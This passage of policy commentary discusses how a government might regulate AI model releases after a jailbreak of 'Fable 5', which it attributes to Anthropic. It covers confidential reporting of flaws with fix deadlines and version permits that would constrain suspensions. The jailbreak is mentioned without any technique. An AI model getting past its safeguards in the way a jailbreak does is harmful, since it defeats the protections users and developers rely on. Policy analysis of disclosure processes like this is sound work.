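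Maldonado and the Center for American Progress also want Congress to set limits. The center worries most about a president abusing the power, while Maldonado is more concerned that foreign customers will stop trusting American AI. She would have officials report a jailbreak to the developer confidentially, give it a set time to fix the flaw, and escalate only if the fix fails. Software companies already handle most security flaws this way. This process would have suited the Fable 5 jailbreak if the flaw was as minor as Anthropic maintains, but the government would still need a faster one for flaws that attackers were already using.

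"De facto licensing" fairly describes the pressure on developers, but a real license also restricts the government, which must have a legal reason to take it away. Anthropic had told officials its release date and heard no objection, but that did not protect it three days after launch. If Anthropic had held a version permit, the government could still have suspended Fable 5 that night, but it would have had to state which condition Anthropic had broken or what danger officials had found, and how Anthropic could get the permit back.
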